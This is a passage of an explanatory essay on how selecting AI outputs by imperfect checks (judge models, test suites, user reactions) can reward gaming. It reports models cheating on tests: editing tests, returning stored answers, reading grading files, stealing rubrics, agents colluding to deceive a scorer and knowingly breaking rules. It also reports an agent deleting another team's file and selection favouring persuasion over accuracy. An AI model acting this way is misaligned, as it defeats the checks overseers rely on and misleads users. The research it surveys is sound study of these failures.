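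In a clear example of a judge's blind spot, Li and Shi had a model produce 15 dense scientific diagrams as computer graphics and asked a judge model to assess screenshots of them. The judge passed 14 as perfect, but a program that measured the position of every element found only three without layout faults. Some faults lay outside the edge of the screenshot, and others were too small for the judge to see, so a method that repaired them would have appeared to achieve nothing when assessed by the judge. Li and Shi also tested both as guides for revising slides. The screenshot judge's feedback made the layout worse, while the measuring program's reports removed about three quarters of the faults. The program also graded the revisions it guided, which explains some of its advantage but not the screenshot judge's failure.

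Random errors, unlike blind spots, don't flatten the curve. They make an average less certain and, as with the graded legal drafts, inflate the highest of several scores. McFadyen and colleagues compared their HealthBench judge with two stronger models and found errors with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The judge scored too high about as often as too low, and the researchers concluded that its unreliability could not explain the gain from repeated runs. But if ten equally good answers had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 0.37 too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the judge tends to make similar errors on the same task, but some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench is still likely to be luck in the marking. Some of the apparent decline after a good answer is likely to be luck too, since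 an unusually lucky mark tends to be followed by a lower one.

One way to test a score is to see whether it rises when there is independent reason to expect better work. WritingBench passes this test reasonably well. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 scored 85.9 and Qwen3-8B about 72, so the scale had plenty of room to show an improvement from thinking, but it showed almost none. HealthBench does less well. In the UK experiment, newer models scored clearly higher on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam at the largest budgets, with rank correlations between release date and score of 0.73 to 0.87. On HealthBench the correlation was 0.07. Newer models may be no better at answering difficult health questions, or the judge may fail to detect the improvement. McFadyen and colleagues list limited medical knowledge, a judge that has reached its limit and an unsuitable experimental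 set-up as possible reasons for the flat curve.

Scores can also exaggerate progress on open-ended work. Judge models, for example, are known to score longer answers higher, so a method that lengthens answers may raise scores without making the answers more useful. Even with perfect judges, a point on a writing scale would not be worth the same as a point on a mathematics test to the people who wanted the work done.

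Blind comparison by specialists would avoid many of these problems. One model would complete the same legal memos or treatment plans at several levels of reasoning effort, and lawyers or doctors would choose between the results without knowing which had taken longer. None of the experiments here did this. Fusing drafts improved results on Thomson Reuters' legal and tax tests, which gives some reason to expect that specialists would see some benefit from extra compute, but fusion is a different method, and most of those tests used their own grading schemes. If specialists preferred the longer-reasoned work where the usual scores stayed flat, the problem would be largely with the scores. The case for a real bias in long reasoning would be much stronger if specialists saw no difference either.

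## Tests in which the answer passes the check and misses the intention

A score for open-ended work may stay flat even though the work has improved. It can also rise when the work is no better, or is worse. The claim that extra compute makes a system pursue the check instead of the user's stated goal depends on this second kind of failure, which can happen in two ways.

If the newsletter function overlooks capital letters and still passes its tests, it contains an accidental error that selection didn't filter out. If it passes by returning stored answers for the five test lists, the model must have aimed at the tests, because no ordinary bug does this. The difference matters for prompted goals because clearer instructions might well stop a model from aiming at the tests, but they can't help a weak test catch accidental errors.

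### Two reward models, one standing in for people

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment on overoptimisation. Measuring it with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. A proxy then picked the best of n answers from a GPT-3 model, and the gold model scored the chosen answer.

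As n grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Write d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of how far selection has shifted the model's answers. The gain in gold score closely followed

d × (α - β × d)

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly it wears away. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict a run with up to 60,000.

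The decline matters more when the peak comes early. If the peak comes at 1,000 answers, the formula implies that sampling 60,000 answers still gives about 91 per cent of the maximum gain, and that the gain disappears only at around 50 billion. In that case, going past the peak mostly wastes computation. If a poor proxy puts the peak at 10 answers, the gain is gone by about 740.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Using a larger model to write the answers did not reduce overoptimisation. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In this experiment, at least, the proxy seems to have determined how far selection could safely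 go.

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mostly because the selected answers are unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better among the ordinary answers in its training data, the proxy might keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

The writing model never sees the score in this design, so the experiment can only show what happens when search selects accidental errors. Gao and colleagues say that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and that the curve may not hold for models that can. The gold standard is also a reward model, built like the proxies, so both may miss errors that people would notice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the basic design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.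 A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fits its results well across proxy sizes and levels of labelling noise. This curve flattens quickly, so better data probably helps less as the dataset grows.

### Stopping before the decline

If true quality peaks and then falls, a developer could try to stop at the peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this peak the hacking threshold. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

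Their correction, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers for which the developer knows both the proxy score and the true quality. It works out how quality varies with an answer's rank, then finds the value of n at which harder selection stops helping. It can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which draws one of the n answers at random with a weight of

e^(λ × score)

Every answer is equally likely to win when λ is zero, and the top-scoring answer nearly always wins when λ is very large. Intermediate values use the score without relying on it completely.

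In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong about the answers it rated highest. When it was wrong about only the top 5 per cent, the tuned soft selection beat ordinary best-of-n by 10 per cent from about 50 draws onwards. They then trained small proxies on an established reward model's verdicts, in some cases with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Where true quality peaked and then fell, tuning kept it near the peak.

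They also state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. This is too strong. If the organiser's note is good only when its score falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, best-of-n returns a good note 10 per cent of the time with one draft, 17 per cent with four, 3 per cent with 20 and 63 per cent with 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which may be a reasonable assumption for many verifiers. But a developer who sees quality fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

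The need for true quality scores is a bigger limitation in practice. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could supply them in a one-time calibration. For the newsletter function, a programmer could write much more thorough tests. For the note, the organiser would need reactions from real subscribers, or would have to trust the stronger model's opinion, and that model's errors could cause the same problem.

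### Essays revised for a model judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used human judges in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. A language model acting as judge criticised each essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and a second copy of the same model, acting as author, rewrote the essay in response. They repeated this five times. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

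Human annotators with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three annotators graded each version, and none saw two versions of the same essay. The researchers also had a copy of the judge model, with no access to the earlier conversation, score each version on its own.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge in the conversation and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Neither model was trained during the process. Something about taking part in the revisions inflated the judge's scores. The gap was not simply due to GPT-3.5 being poor at judging essays, because the fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human ones.

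The likely cause is shared context. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although 23 essays are too few to show that it had disappeared. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model reading the same history start to misread the rubric in the same way. If so, starting the judge with no history in each round would be a simple and fairly effective remedy.

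This experiment is directly relevant to the hope that written instructions will be enough. The goal was set out in a plain-language rubric that the author, the judge and the human graders all had, but the judge's scores still diverged from the graders'. Grammar and punctuation, the most checkable part of the rubric, was the only part on which human and model scores both kept rising with repeated revision. On depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one revision or got worse.

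The author model followed misleading criticism, and the experiment does not show it trying to fool its judge. The models are also old. GPT-4's judge scores were somewhat inflated too, but its human scores rose in the later rounds, so stronger models may have less of this problem.

### Tests that contradict the written task

To find out whether models aim at a check, researchers need tasks where aiming at it and doing the work lead to different results. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such tasks from two existing coding benchmarks: 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. They had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways:

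- In the one-off version, one expected result is wrong. If the written task implies that f(2) is 4, the test demands 5.
- In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a contradictory one joins it, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5.

The researchers told the models to follow the written task, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. An ideal model would pass none of these tasks, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats by breaking the written instructions to pass.

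GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off software repairs and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the conflicting repairs, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, passed 49 per cent. GPT-4.1, an older model, rarely cheated. Stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was much less common on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions.

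The methods the models used to pass the conflicting tests are hard to explain as accidents. In one task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to one program so that it would return a different result the second time the tests called it. Other solutions recognised the particular test and returned the result it required. Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite being told not to.

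The one-off results are more ambiguous, because a model could take an odd test as a clarification of what the user wants. In one task, the written instructions were to replace some outdated database settings, but the altered test passed only if the program still preferred an outdated one. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

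These rates show what models do when the written goal and the check conflict. In the software tasks, several leading models satisfied the check instead of the goal about half the time. The rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat on ordinary work, where an honest program can usually pass.

### How much clearer instructions help

Zhong and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt for the conflicting puzzles. In the loosest of four versions, they asked the model to implement the function according to its specification and pass all the tests. In the strictest, they told it to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if any were flawed, and not to tailor the code to the tests. They forbade changing the tests in all four.

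GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, and o3's fell from above 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The prompt's wording made no statistically significant difference to the models' performance on the original puzzles. These results are strong evidence that stating the goal in the prompt can restrain a model that would otherwise cheat to pass the check.

However, one of the looser prompts asked only for a function that met the specification, without mentioning the tests, and both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The instructions that worked told the model what to do if the tests and the specification disagreed. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* suggests that models may cheat in this way because heavy training on automatically graded tasks leads them to act as though every prompt asked them to win at all costs. The paper also finds that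 small changes in wording affect cheating.

Wording had much less effect on the conflicting software repairs. The researchers had more success, at least with the OpenAI models, when they let a model end the run by submitting a short phrase asking for human help.

| Model | Looser wording | Strict wording | Strict wording and a way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | much smaller change |
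| o3 | not reported | 49% | 12% |

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested instructions on a wider range of models, giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under each of three prompts. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges on average, but only 26.1 per cent honestly. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from the files used for grading. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Cheating rose in four models, but each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt, so chance could explain some of those increases.

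The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the grading system. Telling a model not to use one shortcut may therefore lead it to look for another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a way to study this by planting detectable loopholes in command-line tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them.

Instructions also affect only the model that writes the answers, not the step that selects one. Suppose a prompt has cut cheating on an impossible task to 1 per cent of attempts, and the system draws 20 independent attempts and keeps one that passes. The chance that at least one attempt cheats is 18 per cent, and with 100 attempts it is 63 per cent. Honest attempts can't pass, so the system returns a cheat whenever there is one. Best-of-n could therefore undo much of what careful wording achieved on tasks that are nearly impossible for the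 model, though on ordinary tasks honest passing programs would usually outnumber the cheats. None of these studies tested careful wording together with best-of-n.

Another option is to restrict access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also lost some of their honest performance on the original tasks. Read-only access restored that performance and prevented models from editing the tests, though they could still write code tailored to particular tests. A system can also use hidden tests to choose among finished programs, which leaves accidental errors as the main risk.

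A developer could instead have another model look for cheating. Claude models in this role caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheats on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the software repairs, where they tended to accept plausible excuses. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge was very good at catching unambiguous cheating in programming puzzles, and that extra hidden tests added little.

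### Cheating rates in current models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are over a year old. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often newer models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. It averages the share of cheating runs over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

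| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. Models from the same developer also differ a lot, so cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of making models more capable. Differences in training are a likely explanation, although the tracker can't establish that.

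Gray Swan defines cheating fairly broadly, including tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent followed the letter of the request and missed its intention, but it wasn't exploiting a flawed test.

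A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks (quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). The model's methods included trying to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

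Some models recognise a rule before breaking it, which is further evidence of deliberate aiming. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search records of cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules. It had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because the search may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself, so neither model needed the rules stated more clearly.

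### Whether more computation makes it worse

A model that cheats on its first attempt is evidence that models can pursue a check instead of the stated goal, but not that extra inference-time compute causes this. Few experiments vary only the amount of computation. The best-of-n studies do, but they treat a second reward model's score as true quality. Pan and colleagues varied the number of revisions and used human readers, but they studied a small set of essays and old models.

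*ImpossibleBench* has the most relevant comparison for deliberate cheating. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average cheating rate on the conflicting software repairs rose from 33 to 38 per cent, and the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent. Extra attempts therefore made cheating somewhat more common, but most of it occurred even with a single submission. The number of attempts may not explain all of either increase, because each failed submission also gave the model feedback about the tests. Some of the three-point gain on the original tasks may also be cheating, since most of the suspicious passes that the researchers read from those tasks were cheats.

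Other comparisons change too much at once to isolate the effect of computation. Giving models more tools increased cheating on the software repairs, but tools also create new opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varies the number of tasks an agent must complete in a chain, which changes the work as well as the computation.

There is even less evidence on reasoning effort. Zhong and colleagues held it at a medium setting, or at 4,096 tokens, and Gray Swan's headline figures compare models rather than effort settings. Longer reasoning could plausibly reduce cheating or increase it, because it gives a model more time to notice that two tests contradict each other and stop, but also more time to invent an object that equals every string. Running one model on the conflicting tests at several effort settings would be fairly inexpensive and would show which effect is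 larger.

There is better evidence about searches in which later attempts build on earlier ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other attempts. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Agents then worked on a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose earlier record had also been empty.

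This kind of spread can happen with repeated revision, fusion of drafts and teams of agents with a shared record, but not with independent sampling, because each attempt is made without access to the others. Faisal describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark but exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer.

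In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A system that shares attempts would therefore need to remove rejected cheats from the record, not just label them.

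## Trials that select answers by how people react

Test suites and judge models go wrong because they measure the user's goal imperfectly, but human reactions can mislead even when they are measured exactly. Suppose the newsletter organiser tries several versions of the note on small groups of subscribers, then sends everyone the version that drew the most replies. The count will be correct, but if the organiser wanted subscribers to understand what went wrong with the mailing list, it won't measure whether they did.

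Reactions also let developers score open-ended work in bulk. A political argument or a friendly chat has no answer key, but a company can record whether people changed their minds or kept talking. It can then train a reward model to predict those reactions and use the model to choose among replies. This resembles Christiano's example of trying many appeals on a voter and keeping the ones that work.

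### Picking the most persuasive of twelve replies

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three studies in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds on 707 British political issues. The studies had 76,977 participants, or 42,357 different people, since some took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

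To select replies, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict how far a participant's opinion would have moved by the end of the conversation. Whenever the participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third study. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the top one. This is best-of-n sampling at every turn, because selection leaves the model that writes the replies unchanged. The paper nevertheless classes it as "post-training", together with fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples.

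The researchers switched selection on and off at random to separate its effect from those of prompts and fine-tuning. All changes below are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Models | Replies per turn | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate | "I feel like I learned a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama 3.1 models | 12 | +2.32 | -2.22 | +3.28 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 12 | -0.08 (not significant) | -1.20 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |
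| GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | 20 | +0.80 | -0.30 (not significant) | +0.80 |

The Llama models moved opinion by 7.3 points without selection, so the 2.32 points that selection added are an improvement of about a third. The smaller of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, went from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This 51 per cent increase appears to be the figure that the paper's abstract attributes to post-training.

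Selection helped the stronger models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. The third study had better results than the second for stronger models, but it used different models as well as more replies, so the extra replies may not explain the difference.

### What selection did to accuracy

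A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The paper's most striking falls in accuracy did not come from selecting among replies. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, its persuasive effect rose from 11.8 to 15.4 points, while its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which OpenAI had trained differently. Selection lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by only 2.2 points and had no clear effect on the accuracy of the other models.

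Because the researchers assigned selection at random, it probably caused the small fall in accuracy for the Llama models. But accuracy could only be rated in conversations that contained a checkable claim, which excluded about a quarter of the Llama conversations. Selection also raised the average number of claims by 1.15 per conversation, so the rated conversations with selection may have differed slightly in kind from those without it.

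The false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion. In a separate test, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, and it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

Selection may have increased the number of true claims a listener heard. Across the whole project, an average conversation had 5.6 checkable claims, about 84 per cent of them accurate. Adding 1.15 claims to that average and lowering the accurate share by 2.2 percentage points would give the listener about 0.8 more true claims and 0.3 more false ones.

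The number of claims probably explains only part of the gain in persuasion. When different prompts led models to make more claims, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. If so, the reward model must also have selected for something else in the replies that people responded to, and the published measurements don't identify it.

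### Picking the most engaging of four replies

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, had tried a similar selection step on its own customers two years earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiments. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards.

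The reward model learned from the app's logs, so it needed no manual labeling. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user continued the conversation after it. The published dataset has 50 million partial conversations. GPT-J wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

In the main test, separate groups of new users received, for thirty days, either unselected answers or answers selected by one of three reward models. The table shows the changes relative to unselected answers.

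| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In a thirty-day trial by Chai, the reward model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. Longer conversations were supposed to indicate that people would return to a chatbot, so a company that measured only length would have picked the wrong reward model. Ngo expected slow checks on deployed systems, like this trial, to correct for training signals that are easy to collect.

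Going from four replies to eight lengthened conversations by 6.9 per cent, and going from four to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6 per cent, so each doubling helped by a similar amount. The normal model of selection also predicts that the second doubling should add nearly as much as the first. But each doubling also doubled the computation needed to write replies, and delays made conversations shorter. A deliberate one-second delay shortened them by 3 per cent, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6 per cent. The researchers used four replies in their other experiments.

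The abstract's claim that selection lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent is hard to trace. The largest measured increase from selection alone is 51 per cent, when choosing among four replies. Compounding this with the 13.6 per cent gain from using sixteen would give about 71 per cent, but the paper doesn't report testing the combination directly, and the margin of error for the 13.6 per cent is an unfilled placeholder.

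Besides conversation length and retention, Irvine and colleagues recorded how often users asked for a different reply, which fell by about 8 per cent with all three reward models. They report nothing on loneliness, sleep or time with friends, so the results don't show that users were worse off. People may have talked for longer and come back more often because they enjoyed the entertainment app more, but they could also have done so while wishing they used it less. Only a separate measure of how users were doing could distinguish these explanations.

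### Newer trials on live services

More recent work on chatbots has mostly used people's reactions to train the model, which changes every reply it writes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to write messages that users would mark with a "Love" reaction. They compared two trained versions with the original in a randomised test, using at least a million prompts for each. Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent with moderate training and 28 per cent with aggressive training. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A Love reaction doesn't show whether a reply's advice was good, because a user with a difficult relationship may love a cheerful reply either way.

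Meta did something similar with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight new models raised engagement in week-long randomised tests, by as much as 19.4 per cent on one measure. Meta used predicted reactions to help choose the replies that went into the training data. Its measure of how well the models followed the instructions that defined each character also improved, from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent. Pursuing engagement evidently didn't prevent that improvement, but it may not have caused it either, because Meta collected separate training data on following those instructions.

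Recommendation systems commonly select among candidates at the moment of use. On the main feed of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, a generator proposes about 70 different lists of videos and an evaluator picks one. *SWIM* (2026) tested a new evaluator against the existing one for a week. Time in the app rose by 0.351 per cent, or about 25 seconds a day for someone who watches for two hours, and retention rose by 0.048 per cent. These gains are much smaller than Chai's, but Chai was adding selection for the first time, whereas Kuaishou was improving a selector it already had.

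*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a property service's randomised test in April and May 2026, in which a language model reordered the homes that a search had found. The reordering increased clicks. It also led to 4.8 per cent more scheduled visits, which customers were more likely to care about. People don't usually arrange to see a home just because the listing was eye-catching, so the visits are decent evidence that the clicks reflected real interest, but they don't show whether anyone found a better home.

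None of these newer trials repeats Chai's design with a modern chatbot. A current model might gain less from that design, as stronger models gained less in the persuasion trial.

### Persuading people and helping them find the truth

The persuasion trial supports Christiano's expectation that many attempts help with persuasion, clearly for weaker models but only slightly for stronger ones, with an average gain of 0.63 points. It can't test whether many attempts help less with finding the truth, because every model had to argue for an assigned position. A fair test would need a second group in which the system chose the replies most likely to leave people well informed, and a way to check whether they were.

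Asking people whether they learned something would not be a good enough check on accuracy. With the Llama models, selection made participants feel that they had learned more while the share of accurate claims fell. They may have been partly right, if they heard more true claims overall, but a follow-up study suggests that people are poor judges of accuracy. That study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed conversations with AI and human persuaders, without any selection among replies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

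The follow-up study also found that most of the persuasion wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The 2025 experiment measured opinions a month later only in its first study, which did not use selection, so nobody knows whether the extra 2.32 points lasted.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used questions with known answers and found that persuaders were more successful when they argued for the truth. The advantage was clear for human persuaders but fell just short of statistical significance for AI. Selecting for persuasion might therefore favour the truth a little if a system could choose which side to argue, but a political campaign chooses its side in advance.

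### Adding accuracy to the score

An obvious reply to all this is that a developer can score replies for accuracy as well as persuasion. The case for it is quite strong. Suppose that persuasiveness and accuracy have a correlation of -0.1 among a model's candidate replies, that both follow normal distributions, and that the developer can score both perfectly. Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies then raises persuasiveness by 1.63 standard deviations and lowers accuracy by 0.16. If accuracy counts for a tenth as much as persuasiveness in the score, the loss of accuracy disappears and the gain in persuasiveness is still 1.62. In general, for a correlation of ρ, keeping accuracy level preserves this fraction of the gain:

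√(1 - ρ²)

Even with a correlation of -0.6, the system would keep 80 per cent of the gain.

The persuasion trial suggests that the conflict is mild in practice. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate, with no significant change in persuasion. Combining fine-tuning with selection made the models about 2.6 points more persuasive than the originals and, if the two effects on accuracy simply add up, about 2.7 points more accurate.

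However, a reply can mislead people without making a false claim. The organiser's note could include the true claim that the new program removed 300 duplicate addresses, but leave out that it also removed 40 people who should have stayed on the list. The organiser could add a score for completeness, but only if they thought to do so.

For questions with known answers, a developer could directly score how well a model helps people, by training a reward model to predict whether they end up with the right answer. Christiano's contrast is much weaker for these questions, because helping someone find the truth can be measured too. It still applies to questions such as how to vote, which have no known answer and on which people may reasonably disagree after hearing all the facts.

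The developer also has to want the score to include accuracy. Chai had a commercial reason to consider more than conversation length, because it cared about retention. A campaign that pays to change minds has less reason to score answers for accuracy if its listeners can't tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so any pressure to do so would probably have to come from the model's supplier or the law.

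## Experiments in building checks for open-ended tasks

A developer who scores replies for accuracy as well as persuasiveness adds a goal that search can optimise for. If developers can keep adding goals like this, measurability bias may be temporary. A language model can already read a request, list what a good answer needs and compare a draft with the list, and newer models tend to do this better than older ones. On this view, the newsletter organiser's note is hard to select only because nobody has built a good check for it yet.

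Better checks could bring large gains, because models often produce good answers that nobody picks out. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (July 2026) pooled the attempts from an entire public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. For 98.9 per cent of the tasks, at least one attempt had succeeded. They argue that developers should now scale up verification as they have scaled up generation.

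### Writing the criteria down

The simplest way to select among answers to an open-ended request is to use a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge scores separately. For the organiser's note, the criteria might be that it explains what went wrong, tells subscribers what to do, apologises without grovelling and stays under 150 words. A program can count the words and a judge model can assess the rest. Best-of-n can then pick the answer with the highest total score.

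This kind of rubric also limits how far selection can go. Suppose each draft has a 60 per cent chance of meeting each of the four criteria, independently. About 13 per cent of drafts meet all four, so a set of 20 has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one that does. Further drafts add very little, because the rubric cannot rank drafts that all have full marks. If the judge applies the criteria correctly, this limit prevents overoptimisation. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, some drafts with full marks won't meet all the criteria, and their share limits how often the selected draft does, just as false positives do for a test suite.

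Models can also write the criteria, though not always well. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a study from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write principles for judging each request and then score the competing answers. On difficult chat questions, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1 per cent of the time without principles and 75.9 per cent with its own. Accuracy rose to 77.8 per cent when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the right choice, but a working system could not apply that filter because it would already need to know the right choice.

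The researchers then trained Gemma-2-27B to write better criteria. For each request, the model wrote criteria, used them to critique the answers and scored each answer from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for giving the top score to the answer already labelled best. When using the trained model, the researchers generated many judgements, each with its own criteria, and added up the scores. In one version, a second model first discarded the half of the judgements that looked least reliable. The table shows average accuracy across several tests of judging.

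| Judgements per request | All judgements counted | Weaker half discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

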